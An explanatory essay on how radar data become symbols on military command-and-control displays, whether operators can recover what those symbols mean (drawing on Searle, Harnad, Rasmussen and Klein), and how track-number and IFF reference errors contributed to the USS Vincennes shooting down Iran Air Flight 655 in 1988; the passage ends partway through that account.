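# Symbols on military command and control displays, and whether operators can recover the meaning behind them

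## How a sensor reading becomes a symbol on a screen

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment through which a military commander directs forces. A C2 display is a screen that shows the commander where forces, aircraft, ships and places of interest are, usually as symbols rather than pictures. Each symbol is a standard mark laid over a map that stands for an object, a unit or an event. For example, an air-defence officer aboard a warship usually cannot see the aircraft that the ship may have to shoot at, and instead sees a small coloured mark with some text beside it.

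Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have asked whether operators can work back from a symbol to the object it represents. The symbol may refer to a different object from the one the operator has in mind, or its label may give the wrong identity or type, or be out of date. Patrick Hew, an analyst at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, uses one such failure as a test case in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2017). On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Whether anyone could have recovered the truth from the ship's displays depends partly on what the symbols contained, which depends on how equipment and people produce them.

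### Why displays use symbols

Allies need to read one another's maps, so the British and French armies partly harmonised their map symbols during the First World War, using red for the enemy and blue for allies. The British had previously marked their own troops in red, after the colour of their coats. The present system is broadly based on one that the US Army Corps of Engineers devised in 1917 and NATO later adapted. Two closely aligned standards, the American MIL-STD-2525 and NATO's APP-6, now define it. NATO (2011) gave coalition interoperability as the purpose of an earlier edition of APP-6.

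The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the fourth revision of MIL-STD-2525, also argues that people take in a graphic faster than text alone, and that this advantage matters more when readers differ in language, service and experience. The Department cites no experiment for this, and it compares symbols with text, not with the sensor data underneath them. Its guidance on legibility is more specific. Every symbol should still work in a single colour or when drawn by hand, and the standard lists colour ranges that testers validated against a variety of backgrounds.

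The best reason to use symbols is probably that they reduce the volume of data. Suppose a radar turns once every six seconds and sorts what it receives into 360 bearings and 1,000 steps of range (round figures, for illustration). It produces 360,000 readings per turn, or 3.6 million a minute, nearly all of them noise. If forty aircraft are in range, forty symbols replace all those readings. Symbols also take little data to send, since another ship's computer can redraw one from a short numeric code.

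### Sensors that show and sensors that infer

Only some sensors lead to symbols. Hew separates extended human sensors from object-inferencing sensors. An extended human sensor, such as a video camera, presents its measurements to a person as if that person were standing where the sensor is. An object-inferencing sensor, such as radar, runs an algorithm over its measurements to infer that an object exists and has certain properties. A symbol is the natural way to display this output because it is already an inference about an object. Air and missile defence depends heavily on such sensors because radar reaches farther than cameras do.

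An extended human sensor differs from an object-inferencing one more in its processing than in its hardware. Hew's example is a digital camera, which changes from the first kind to the second when face-detection software is added. An object-inferencing sensor can also become an extended human sensor, at least in part. Early radar operators watched the raw echoes on a tube and inferred for themselves which were aircraft. This took skill, and the echoes did not look like aircraft. Automated processing later replaced the operator's judgement, and many systems no longer displayed the evidence behind it.

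### One aircraft, step by step

Suppose an airliner is 75 kilometres from a warship. The ship's radar sends out a pulse, and a faint echo returns half a millisecond later. The radar calculates the range from this delay, t, using R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, and takes the bearing from the direction the antenna was pointing. At that distance, a beam one degree wide spans about 1.3 kilometres, and a simple one-microsecond pulse cannot separate objects less than 150 metres apart in range. The airliner is only about 50 metres long, so it falls into a single resolution cell, which the radar records as one number, the strength of the echo. Some radars recover more, such as speed from the shift in frequency, but a basic search radar loses the aircraft's size, shape and markings before any software processes the signal.

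Noise also produces energy in every cell, so engineers have to fix a threshold above which a reading counts as a detection. In Hew's description, radar infers an object when the returning energy is concentrated enough in space, time and frequency. The textbook mathematics shows what the threshold trades away. For a common type of receiver, the chance that noise alone exceeds T times its own average power is

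P(false alarm) = e^(−T).

With T at 13.8 the chance is one in a million per cell, and a radar with 360,000 cells raises a false alarm about once every three turns. With T at 9.2 the chance is one in ten thousand, and the same radar raises about 36 false alarms per turn. Real aircraft pay for the stricter setting. If an aircraft's echo fluctuates from turn to turn and averages S times the noise, a standard model gives

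P(detection) = e^(−T/(1+S)).

For S = 20, the radar detects the aircraft on 52 per cent of turns with the strict threshold and 65 per cent with the loose one. A detection is therefore uncertain, and whoever set the threshold chose the odds in advance. The software discards everything below the threshold. Often it also discards how far each echo exceeded it, so a barely passing echo and an overwhelming one are both recorded only as "detected".

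A detection belongs to one turn of the antenna. To follow a moving object, the software has to decide which detections belong together, a step that engineers call association. At 450 knots the airliner covers three-quarters of a nautical mile between turns. From the last few positions the software predicts the next one, searches a small region around the prediction (the gate), and treats a detection inside it as the same aircraft. It then corrects the estimate by some fraction α of the error:

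new estimate = prediction + α × (measurement − prediction).

Designers usually require several detections before the software opens a new record, for example three in five turns, and they let the software continue an existing record from predictions for a while when detections stop. The result is a track, the system's running record of one presumed object. The Department of Defense defines a track, in the sense that concerns displays, as a series of "related contacts". At this stage, the software has inferred that the contacts are related because the object here now is the same one that was there six seconds ago. Simple trackers discard the pairings they reject. If two aircraft cross inside one gate, their records can swap, leaving each aircraft with the other's history.

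Each track then receives a track number, which people and machines use to refer to it. A ship working alone could count upwards, but ships that share tracks over a radio data link typically draw from separate blocks of numbers so that no two ships issue the same one. Two ships that detect the same airliner may therefore each open a track and give it a different number. Software or an operator then has to infer that the two tracks represent the same object, keep one number and retire the other. Anyone still using the retired number is then referring to no track at all, or to a different object if the system reissues the number. This kind of confusion was part of the Vincennes case.

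So far the track has a position, a course and a speed, but no identity. To identify the aircraft, the ship uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that interrogates the aircraft's transponder on 1030 megahertz and reads the coded reply on 1090 megahertz. In the mode that civil and military aircraft share for air traffic control, the reply is a four-digit code with each digit from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. Another mode reports altitude, and military aircraft also have encrypted modes that only their own side should be able to answer.

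Identifying an aircraft from its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) system takes two inferences. The first is that the reply belongs to a particular track, because it seemed to come from the same place as the echo. The second is that the code indicates the kind of aircraft, which is less certain than it looks because military aircraft also carry the mode used by civil aircraft. A missing reply is even weaker evidence, since the transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code, or the interrogator may have missed the answer. Despite its name, IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile.

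An operator or a set of software rules then assigns an identity by weighing the reply together with speed, altitude, route and origin. This step compresses the information more than any other, reducing perhaps a dozen observations of varying quality to one word from a short list. The Department of Defense takes most of its definitions of these words from a NATO agreement on identification.

| Code | Identity | Colour | What it means |
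|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pending | Yellow | Nobody has yet put the track through identification |
| 1 | Unknown | Yellow | Someone has evaluated the track without identifying it |
| 2 | Assumed friend | Blue | Characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend |
| 3 | Friend | Blue | The track belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly party |
| 4 | Neutral | Green | The track neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
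| 5 | Suspect | Red | Characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile |
| 6 | Hostile | Red | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat |

Strictly, the Department treats pending as a condition and counts only the other six as standard identities. An operator in a hurry can confuse pending with unknown, but a pending track has not yet been evaluated, while an unknown track has been evaluated without being identified. Hostile is a judgement about threat and, by definition, does not necessarily give clearance to fire. There are also more specific terms, such as "zombie" for a suspect air track that is following air traffic control rules or a recognised traffic pattern. The distinction is useful because such a track may be an airliner, but the identity code has no digit for zombie and records it only as suspect.

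### The grammar of a symbol

The last step turns the track's record into a drawing. MIL-STD-2525 and APP-6 build most symbols from the same parts. One part is the frame, a border whose shape shows the object's identity and domain. Frames are open at the bottom for aircraft, open at the top for submarines, and closed for land units and surface ships. A hostile land unit has a diamond frame, a friendly one a rectangle, a neutral one a square, and an unknown one a four-lobed outline. The frame's line can also show status. It is solid if the object is present at that location and dashed if the object is expected or suspected to be there.

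The fill, which is the colour inside the frame, also shows identity, but less precisely, because seven conditions share four colours. Suspect and hostile are both red and differ only in the line pattern of the frame. Because that pattern already marks suspect, assumed friend and pending tracks, the Department of Defense rules that symbols with those frames do not show status. A viewer who sees that the identity is in doubt therefore cannot tell from the frame whether the position is also in doubt.

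The icon in the middle shows the type of object, such as a fighter or a ferry. Modifiers add detail with small marks or up to three characters above and below the icon. Everything outside the frame is an amplifier, either text in fixed positions or graphics such as a line showing speed and direction. Each amplifier field has a letter: T for the track number, P for IFF codes, X for altitude, Z for speed.

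Designers may also fill civilian symbols with purple, except those with a suspect or hostile identity, which must stay red. On a display that uses this option, an aircraft loses the colour that marks it as civilian when someone judges it to be a threat. The icon can still show a civilian type if the display shows icons and the track has the right one.

### Decoding one symbol

Computers exchange the core of a symbol as a symbol identification code, which in the 2014 edition has twenty digits. Consider 10060100001101040000.

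| Digits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | Version of the code tables, here the original 2014 set |
| 3 | 0 | Context: a real event (1 would be an exercise, 2 a simulation) |
| 4 | 6 | Identity: hostile |
| 5–6 | 01 | Symbol set: air |
| 7 | 0 | Status: present at the place shown |
| 8 | 0 | Headquarters, task force or dummy: nothing specified |
| 9–10 | 00 | Unit size, mobility or towed array: nothing specified |
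| 11–12 | 11 | Entity: military |
| 13–14 | 01 | Entity type: fixed wing |
| 15–16 | 04 | Entity subtype: fighter |
| 17–18 | 00 | First modifier: none |
| 19–20 | 00 | Second modifier: none |

A display that receives this code draws a red air frame with a fighter icon inside. The text around it comes from the rest of the track's data. A full set might include a track number in field T, "FL 290" in field X for a flight level of 29,000 feet, an IFF code in field P, and "05101530ZDEC2026" in field W, meaning the information dates from 10:15:30 Greenwich time on 5 December 2026.

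The code for a neutral civilian fixed-wing aircraft is 10040100001201000000. It differs from the hostile fighter's in three digits: the fourth (6 becomes 4), the twelfth (1 becomes 2) and the sixteenth (4 becomes 0). The third digit matters as much, because it separates a real hostile, which has the digits 06 for context and identity, from a "faker", a friendly aircraft that plays the enemy in an exercise, which has 16. A compact code has to express large differences in meaning through small changes, as does the drawing, so this is not a design flaw. But a reader who has only the finished symbol cannot detect a three-digit error, because an erroneous code produces a symbol just as crisp as a correct one.

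### The editions in force

The current American edition is MIL-STD-2525E, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), dated 31 December 2022. NATO (2023) published APP-6(E) on 1 October 2023. Both have since been amended. Mission Command's *mil-sym-java*, an open-source drawing library that grew out of US Army command software, supports Change 1 to the American edition and partly supports a second version of NATO's. The makers of map.army, an online military mapping tool, say the committee in charge is working on MIL-STD-2525F.

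The catalogue entry for the 2022 edition gives the same purpose as its predecessor and lists no changes. In 2008, the Department of Defense replaced the term "affiliation" with "standard identity" and separated the frames for space from those for aircraft. Earlier editions had tried to define every possible symbol in advance, but in 2014 the Department replaced that list with components that software assembles into symbols. It also brought the standard closer to NATO's and added symbols for cyberspace. The map.army developers point out that software now needs a dictionary of valid combinations, which is why they keep their free demonstration on the 2008 edition.

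Old editions persist after a new one appears. ArcGIS's *Military symbology styles*, the documentation for a widely used commercial mapping system, lists eight editions of the two standards that the software supports at the same time. This is partly why the first two digits of the code identify the edition. In the Mission Command library, 11 marks the amended 2014 edition and 15 the amended 2022 one, so a receiving system can determine which tables the sender used.

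### Where age, reliability and doubt can appear

The standard has fields for much of the information the chain discards. The Department of Defense's 2014 edition includes several that are relevant to how far an operator should trust a symbol.

| Field | Name | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| W | Date-time group | A date and time, to the second in its longest form |
| J | Evaluation rating | Reliability of the source, A to F, and credibility of the report, 1 to 6 |
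| AH | Area of uncertainty | An ellipse, box or line of bearing where the object most likely is |
| AI | Dead reckoning trailer | How far the software has moved the symbol since the last report |
| AR | Special designator | A mark for tracks that are not in real time, among other uses |

A rating of B2 in field J means that the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true, while F6 means that neither the source's reliability nor the report's truth can be judged. The area of uncertainty depends on the last report and the accuracy of the sensor that made it, so it describes only doubt about position. An operator can express doubt about identity by choosing "suspect" over "hostile" or by using the credibility rating, but no field gives the odds that the label is right.

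All of these are amplifiers, which are optional. To limit clutter, the Department advises that displays use only the essential ones. A system can comply with the standard while showing a frame and fill with no icon, or just a coloured dot. The Department gives the example of an operator who reduces friendly forces to dots and keeps full symbols for possible threats. Reducing a threat to a dot would remove the line pattern and leave suspect and hostile tracks the same red. A compliant display therefore need not show age, reliability or uncertainty, and whether a particular operations room shows them depends on its software and settings. The advice is a sensible way to limit clutter, since five extra fields for each of forty aircraft would add two hundred items to the screen. Experiments have since tested ways to show uncertainty without adding so much clutter. The twenty-digit code has no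 place for any of the five fields either, so they reach another ship only if the systems send them separately.

When reports stop, the software may use dead reckoning, moving the symbol along the object's last known course at its last known speed. The Department has the symbol drawn with the status "present", reasoning that the calculation gives the object's position now. After one minute without a report, a 450-knot airliner's symbol is 7.5 nautical miles from the last place where any sensor detected the aircraft. An optional dotted line, called a trailer, connects the symbol to that place. If the trailer is off and no time is displayed, an extrapolated position looks the same as a measured one.

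The standard has even less room for recording a track's origin. One icon, "MAN", marks tracks that an operator created by hand, though these tracks are not sent to other units. For other tracks, no field in the 2014 list is meant for naming the sensor, database or person behind a label. An operator who wanted to pass that on would have to type it into a twenty-character free-text field.

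## What it means to understand a symbol

An operator looking at a red air symbol may know three separate things about it. The first is the convention that a red frame of this shape means a hostile aircraft. The second is the evidence that put it on the screen, perhaps a run of radar detections, a missing IFF reply and an officer's opinion of the aircraft's course. The third is what it implies for the decision, for example that the ship has four minutes before the aircraft can launch a missile.

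A person can easily have one of these three kinds of understanding without the others. A recruit can learn the symbol frames from flash cards in an afternoon without hearing of a detection threshold. A radar technician may know exactly how a track was produced but not know whether an aircraft of that type threatens the ship. Tests of symbol recognition measure knowledge of the convention, which is probably the least likely of the three to fail in a trained crew.

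### The Chinese Room

The best-known example of handling symbols without understanding them is in the philosopher Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for choosing which characters to hand out in response to others. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside see the characters they send in as questions and the ones they get back as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He is doing syntactic processing, which means handling symbols by rules about their form, without regard to what they stand for.

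Philosophers have argued about the conclusion ever since. The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside the original article, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. But only the premise matters for an operations room, and it is much harder to dispute: a person can produce correct outputs without knowing what they are about. The mathematician Alan Turing had described such a case in 1948. He wrote a chess program as instructions on paper, and the person carrying them out did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the strings of letters and numbers were moves.

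Hew puts a commander in Searle's Chinese room. Military symbols replace the Chinese characters, the display replaces the slot they arrive through, and the control panel replaces the slot for the answers. In Hew's sample rule, the commander sets a flag to true if a mark shaped like a small house moves inside a circle. Anyone can follow this rule without knowing whether the mark stands for a missile or a ferry, why the circle has that radius, or what happens once the flag changes.

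Now suppose the circle shows how close a certain fighter must come to launch its missile, and the flag releases the ship's own missiles. A commander who knows this can also tell when the rule no longer applies. If the fighter carries a newer missile with twice the range, for example, a commander who knows only the rule will still wait for the mark to reach the circle.

Hew accepts that nobody is likely to run a battle from a literal rulebook, but thinks that memorising the rules makes no difference and that following them from habit is worse. Searle had argued similarly against critics who held that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man inside does not. He replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and still understand no Chinese.

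The critics have a stronger case aboard a ship. According to Spinuzzi (2012), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied naval navigation teams, argued that the man does not know Chinese but that the room, for practical purposes, does. In his notes for students, UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, Hutchins calls it a serious mistake to assume that a social system has the same cognitive properties as the people in it. In an operations room, the operator at the IFF console may know that a reply was doubtful while the commander sees only the resulting label. The team then has the knowledge, but it can inform the commander's decision only if someone passes it on in time.

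### Connecting a mark to its object

The comparison with Searle's room fails in one respect, because the man in the room doesn't know what any character means, whereas an operator knows what an aircraft is. A related puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad helps show what the operator may still be missing. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every entry leads only to more entries, never to the things the words refer to. A person who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because their first language already connects to the world, but a person with no language never could.

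Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. To solve it, he proposed that some basic words must connect directly to what people perceive, and that other words can then connect to perception through them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

By Harnad's standard, an operator's symbols are already grounded, since "hostile fighter" means something to anyone who has seen a fighter. But that standard concerns kinds of things, and the operator may still lack the link between a particular mark and a particular aircraft 75 kilometres away. Grounding a symbol on a command display therefore means connecting it to its object through the evidence that produced it.

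Hew uses the word in roughly this way. The commander in question now understands the information, as if it were in plain English, but cannot check it. Hew asks that the commander be able to confirm that the sensor is working and that the crew is using it in conditions for which trials or simulations have cleared it. Hew concedes that this requirement does not follow directly from Searle's argument, and defends it with a separate argument that a commander who cannot confirm these things loses moral agency. The requirement is sensible but too weak. Inspecting the radar would not reveal that the tracker had swapped two crossing aircraft, so the operator also needs to know what supports the particular symbol on the display.

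### Down conversion and up conversion

Meaning can also be lost between people who each understand their own work. Hew calls turning meaning into symbols "down conversion" and turning symbols back into meaning "up conversion."

Suppose an identification officer thinks that a track is probably the scheduled flight to Muscat, although it is north of its usual route and nobody has heard it on the radio. The officer selects "neutral", and the system sends a 4 in the identity digit. Some down conversion is unavoidable, because the officer has to put the thought into a form that another ship's computer can receive. A second officer on that ship sees a green frame. To up convert it adequately, she would have to recover something like the original thought, that the track is probably an airliner but there are two grounds for doubt. The green frame shows neither, so she would have to ask about them,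 and she has no particular reason to do so.

Hew turned to handovers after having trouble with a simpler hypothesis, that the design of an operations room had led the commander and crew to process symbols like the man in Searle's room. Establishing this would require knowing what other people were thinking. Handovers are easier to study because they leave messages, keystrokes and recordings. They also explain how competent people can act for a few seconds as though they understood nothing, since one person can pass a number or code to another without either of them thinking about the object it represents.

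As a working definition, an operator can recover a symbol's meaning if, in the time available, they can say which object it stands for, what evidence supports its label, how old that evidence is, and how the decision would change if the label were wrong. The definition describes an ability, so it does not require the operator to go through the whole list each time a symbol appears.

### Rasmussen's signals, signs and symbols

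Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had worked on the design of a reactor control room, made a similar distinction in 1983 from the study of skilled work. He described three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar situation triggers a rule the person has learned from instruction or experience. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to set a goal explicitly, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and test possible plans against it.

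People use information differently at each level, and Rasmussen gave each use its own name. A signal guides movement directly, a sign triggers a rule, and a symbol is something to reason with. *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, an essay on his work, gives everyday examples: the height of mercury in a thermometer is a signal, a red traffic light is a sign, and the error log of a computer service is a symbol.

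Rasmussen used a flow meter to show that the same instrument can serve as a signal, a sign or a symbol. An operator who keeps adjusting a valve to hold the needle on its mark is using the needle as a signal. If the valve is shut and the needle still shows a flow, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter, using the needle as a sign. If the needle shows a flow even after recalibration, it becomes a symbol in Rasmussen's sense, because the operator now has to think about the plant and may suspect a leak.

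Rasmussen generally distinguishes signals, signs and symbols by what the observer intends and expects, not by the form of the display, so one red air symbol can play all three roles. His terms clash awkwardly with military usage, because a military symbol that triggers a drilled response is what he calls a "sign".

| What the operator does | Rasmussen's term for the mark | Rasmussen's level |
|---|---|---|
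| Keeps a cursor on the mark as it moves | Signal | Skill-based |
| Sees the mark cross a warning line and makes the radio call that the drill requires | Sign | Rule-based |
| Wonders why an attacker would fly so slowly, and what else could have produced the track | Symbol | Knowledge-based |

Responding to a sign differs from syntactic processing, although Hew's remarks about habit make it easy to equate the two. The man in Searle's room follows someone else's rules about shapes that mean nothing to him, whereas an operator's rule often comes from past experience of what worked, and the operator can usually name the state of the world that the sign refers to. In Rasmussen's account, however, signs cannot support reasoning about a disturbance that nobody has met before.

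Rasmussen illustrated the danger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. One operator told Congress that he had taken a high reading on the level gauge to mean the system held too much water, because he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure. The reactor was actually losing coolant. Another operator said the crew had been trying to work out which procedure applied, but none existed for what was happening.

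### Three imaginary crews

Suppose three crews each have the same hostile symbol on the screen. One crew knows every frame, icon and amplifier, and could decode the twenty-digit identification code from memory, but knows nothing about the sensors behind the display. When reports stop and the software moves the symbol by dead reckoning, this crew thinks the aircraft is flying in a straight line. They understand more than the man in Searle's room, since they know what a hostile aircraft is and may know what to do about one. They will perform well as long as the display is right, but they do not meet the definition because they cannot say what evidence supports the hostile label.

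Another crew sees the raw radar returns but understands less, despite being closer to the evidence, because nobody aboard can tell which smear is the aircraft. Searle dealt with a similar case when some critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, so that its symbols would connect to real things. He answered that the camera's output would reach the man in the room as more characters. Raw data can ground a symbol only for someone who has learned to read the data, as early radar operators did, so giving a crew access to it will not help without training.

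The hardest case is an expert crew that reacts from habit and is right. By Hew's reasoning, habit makes the crew more like the man in the room, which seems too harsh. If asked, the officer in charge might be able to say at once which aircraft it was, how the crew knew, and what would have made them hold back. In that case the crew could recover the meaning but did not need to. If the officer has no answer, the crew was right only because the situation resembled earlier ones. The two kinds of crew behave differently only when something unfamiliar produces a picture they have seen before.

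### When habit is a skill and when it is a hazard

Experienced crews work largely by recognition. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* draws on interviews with 31 experienced people who worked with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. They described 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was going on. The operators made all 103 either by feature matching, which means comparing events with a known pattern, or by building a story to explain them. Feature matching accounted for 87 per cent of the exchanges of information involved, and story building for 12 per cent. Recognition also supplied 95 per cent of the courses of action. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on people's memories of their own thinking.

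Crews can hardly check the evidence behind every symbol, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave unchecked. If checking one symbol takes twenty seconds, checking forty takes more than thirteen minutes, and an airliner at 450 knots covers 100 nautical miles in that time.

Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, examines how experts do this, drawing on interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and naval officers. In Klein's account, an expert who recognises a situation as typical knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter and how people usually respond. The expert also knows what to expect next, which makes the habit reasonably safe, because if events go differently, the expert suspects that the diagnosis was wrong and looks again. Hew's rule about the mark and the circle includes no expectations, so nothing that happens afterwards could make someone who knows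 only the rule doubt it.

Klein's example of story building comes from the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian F-4 fighters were circling the end of their runway, and each orbit brought them closer to an American cruiser and the unarmed flagship it was escorting. The fighters turned on their search radars. Then the lead fighter locked its fire-control radar onto one of the ships, which counted as a hostile act and would have justified firing.

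The cruiser's commander tried to imagine the F-4 pilots planning an attack, but their behavior did not fit. A pilot planning an attack would not fly around in plain view or leave his radar on while heading away from the target, especially when Iran was struggling to keep its radars in repair. Everything they did made sense as harassment. The commander broke the radar locks, sent warnings, set a minimum distance at which he would engage, and told his crew to watch for the turn away that follows a missile launch. Eventually the F-4s left.

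The incident is a clear example of a commander treating a radar lock as a symbol in Rasmussen's sense when the rules allowed him to treat it as a sign. He used knowledge that was not on any display, about how fighter pilots behave and the state of Iranian equipment. Klein does not say the commander was proved right, and one incident that ended well is weak evidence that building stories leads to better decisions.

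Knowledge from outside the display matters more than Hew's account allows. Hew sees story building as a way of grounding symbols, because a decision-maker who cannot find a plausible meaning for them will reject them. But a decision-maker who builds a story only from what is on the screen is checking the symbols against one another, much as a Chinese dictionary explains Chinese words with other Chinese words. If several symbols share the same mistake, the story will be coherent but false. Klein says people can also keep a bad story by explaining away each awkward fact without noticing how many they have explained away. He thinks the captain of the Vincennes was probably building a story too.

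Klein attributes most bad decisions to inexperience. In a review of about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses, the people involved admitted to 25 mistakes, 21 of which came from inexperience. This surely undercounts them, since people cannot admit to mistakes they never discovered.

One of Klein's cases describes a flight engineer who knew the convention and the drill but not the evidence. During a simulated flight, an engine's oil pressure fell and he reduced its power. This reduced the flow of fuel, which also helps to cool the engine, so the temperature rose. The engineer took the rising temperature as a sign that the oil system was about to fail, and shut the engine down. He had learned about the connection between power and temperature in training but forgotten it, so he read the gauge correctly without realising that he had caused the rise.

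Reading a symbol by rule is efficient as long as the situation resembles the ones that produced the rule and someone would notice if that changed. A new opponent, or a software update that changes how tracks form, can end the resemblance while the symbols stay the same. The change is harder to notice when the display doesn't show the times or sources of its data.

### How an observer could tell

Correct decisions do not show whether a crew understands its symbols, because all three imaginary crews might make the same one. Hew calls diagnosing understanding extremely difficult in principle. Critics raised a version of this difficulty when they asked Searle how anyone knows that other people understand Chinese. He replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how to detect it. A navy does have to detect it, but it can settle for testing whether a crew has the ability described in the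 working definition, which is easier than finding out what is in the crew's minds.

Trainers could change a symbol when nothing about the aircraft has changed, for example by giving a track a new number while the crew is discussing it. Only people who are following the aircraft rather than the number will adjust correctly. Trainers could also cut off the radar reports and turn the aircraft while the software keeps moving the symbol straight ahead, to see whether anyone asks how old the position is. Or they could stop the exercise and ask which aircraft the symbol stands for, how the crew knows, and what would change their minds. A crew that knows only the marks on the display would be unable to give a good explanation of how it knows.

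These tests are all imperfect. A question can prompt thinking that would not otherwise have happened, and a crew in an exercise expects tricks. People asked to explain their actions afterwards may invent reasons. Rasmussen was unsure whether such explanations reveal mental processes, but found them useful for identifying which level someone was working at, because people use different concepts at each level. For example, someone who talks about which procedure applies is probably following rules, while someone who talks about where the water is going is probably reasoning about the plant.

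Success in an exercise also shows only that a crew can recover a symbol's meaning, not that it always will. After a real incident, investigators usually have to rely on recordings, logs and people's memories. These can show where some meaning was lost in a handover, but they seldom establish what anyone in the room understood at the time.

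## When a symbol refers to the wrong object: the USS Vincennes, 1988

The computers of the Aegis air-defence system aboard USS Vincennes kept an unusually good record of the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, including radar tracks, transponder replies and many of the operators' button presses. Investigators therefore knew where the airliner was at almost every second. But nobody recorded the internal voice circuit that carried reports to the captain, Will Rogers, so investigators had to rely on the crew's memories of what they told one another about the airliner.

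Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Two of his superiors, General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments.

Hew identifies two errors from that morning, one involving an IFF reply and the other a track number. Both are failures of reference, in which someone uses a symbol, name or number to mean one object and the system connects it to another. Unlike a wrong label, a failure of reference can occur even when all the data are accurate. If a receptionist looks up the wrong John Smith, the address she reads out is correctly recorded but belongs to someone else.

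### The last seven minutes

At 10:13 Iranian time, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on a group of Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both airliners and fighters. Its route took it over the battle. The cruiser's crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July.

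The table compares what the ship's computers recorded with what people aboard believed or did. It uses the Department of Defense timeline, converted to local time, and gives distances in nautical miles from the ship. The times in the last column are less certain because Fogarty's team had to estimate some of them from testimony.

| Time | What the systems recorded | What people aboard believed or did |
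|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet; civil-mode reply 6760; track number 4474 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; the number changes to 4131 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; civil-mode reply only | The supervisor sees a military reply and announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
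| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire; some operators later recall a descent starting |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins calling out updates whenever the voice circuit is free |
| 10:24:05 | Inside 12 miles, above 12,370 feet | After reports of falling altitude and rising speed, Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet; the first missile hits | Several operators later recall 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

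The airliner climbed from take-off until the missile hit it, stayed inside its airway, and never exceeded 385 knots. Rogers, who had known of it as a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds, believed it was an F-14 diving towards his ship.

The first label contained almost no evidence about this particular aircraft, because crews had standing instructions to treat every track from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". Crist later had that order corrected. The airline schedule did not help either, because the flight was late.

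### A reply from another aircraft

An Aegis operator could select a track, or "hook" it, to see its details. The identification supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. He had a separate IFF readout that accepted replies only from around a chosen distance, a setting called the range gate. The gate did not follow a hooked track, so he had to move it by hand. He left it on Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew towards the ship.

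According to the timeline, at about 10:20 this readout displayed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. By then the airliner was 13 miles closer to the ship than the airport was, but both were on a bearing of about 25 degrees from the ship, so they could not be distinguished by direction. The weather may also have helped a distant reply reach the ship. Conditions that day allowed ducting, in which layers of air bend radio waves back towards the surface and carry them beyond their usual range.

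If this account is right, the radar had detected a real aircraft and the IFF equipment had received a real reply, but the crew was wrong to link them. Hew calls this syntactic processing, because the crew linked the two by where they appeared on a display, when the aircraft were miles apart.

The account had more official support than Hew suggests in calling it plausible speculation that officials never confirmed. Fogarty's formal opinion was that the supervisor had matched the reply to the wrong aircraft. Crowe and Crist both accepted that another aircraft could have been the source, but nobody established which aircraft had replied.

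Two pieces of evidence could have exposed the error. The ship's main command system, which tied IFF replies to track numbers, recorded only 6760 for the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the senior officers, also interrogated the aircraft again after the F-14 announcement and received only the civil-mode reply. But military aircraft use that mode too, so no number of civil-mode replies could rule out an F-14 or contradict the single Mode II reply the crew had already accepted.

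### How 4474 came to mean another aircraft

The track-number account comes mainly from Dotterway's 1992 thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, which combines the inquiry's data with interviews with Rogers. Vincennes first assigned the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and reported it over the data link as 4131, a number outside the block assigned to Sides. Aegis correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft. It kept 4131 and signaled the other ships to drop 4474, but did not alert its own operators to the change.

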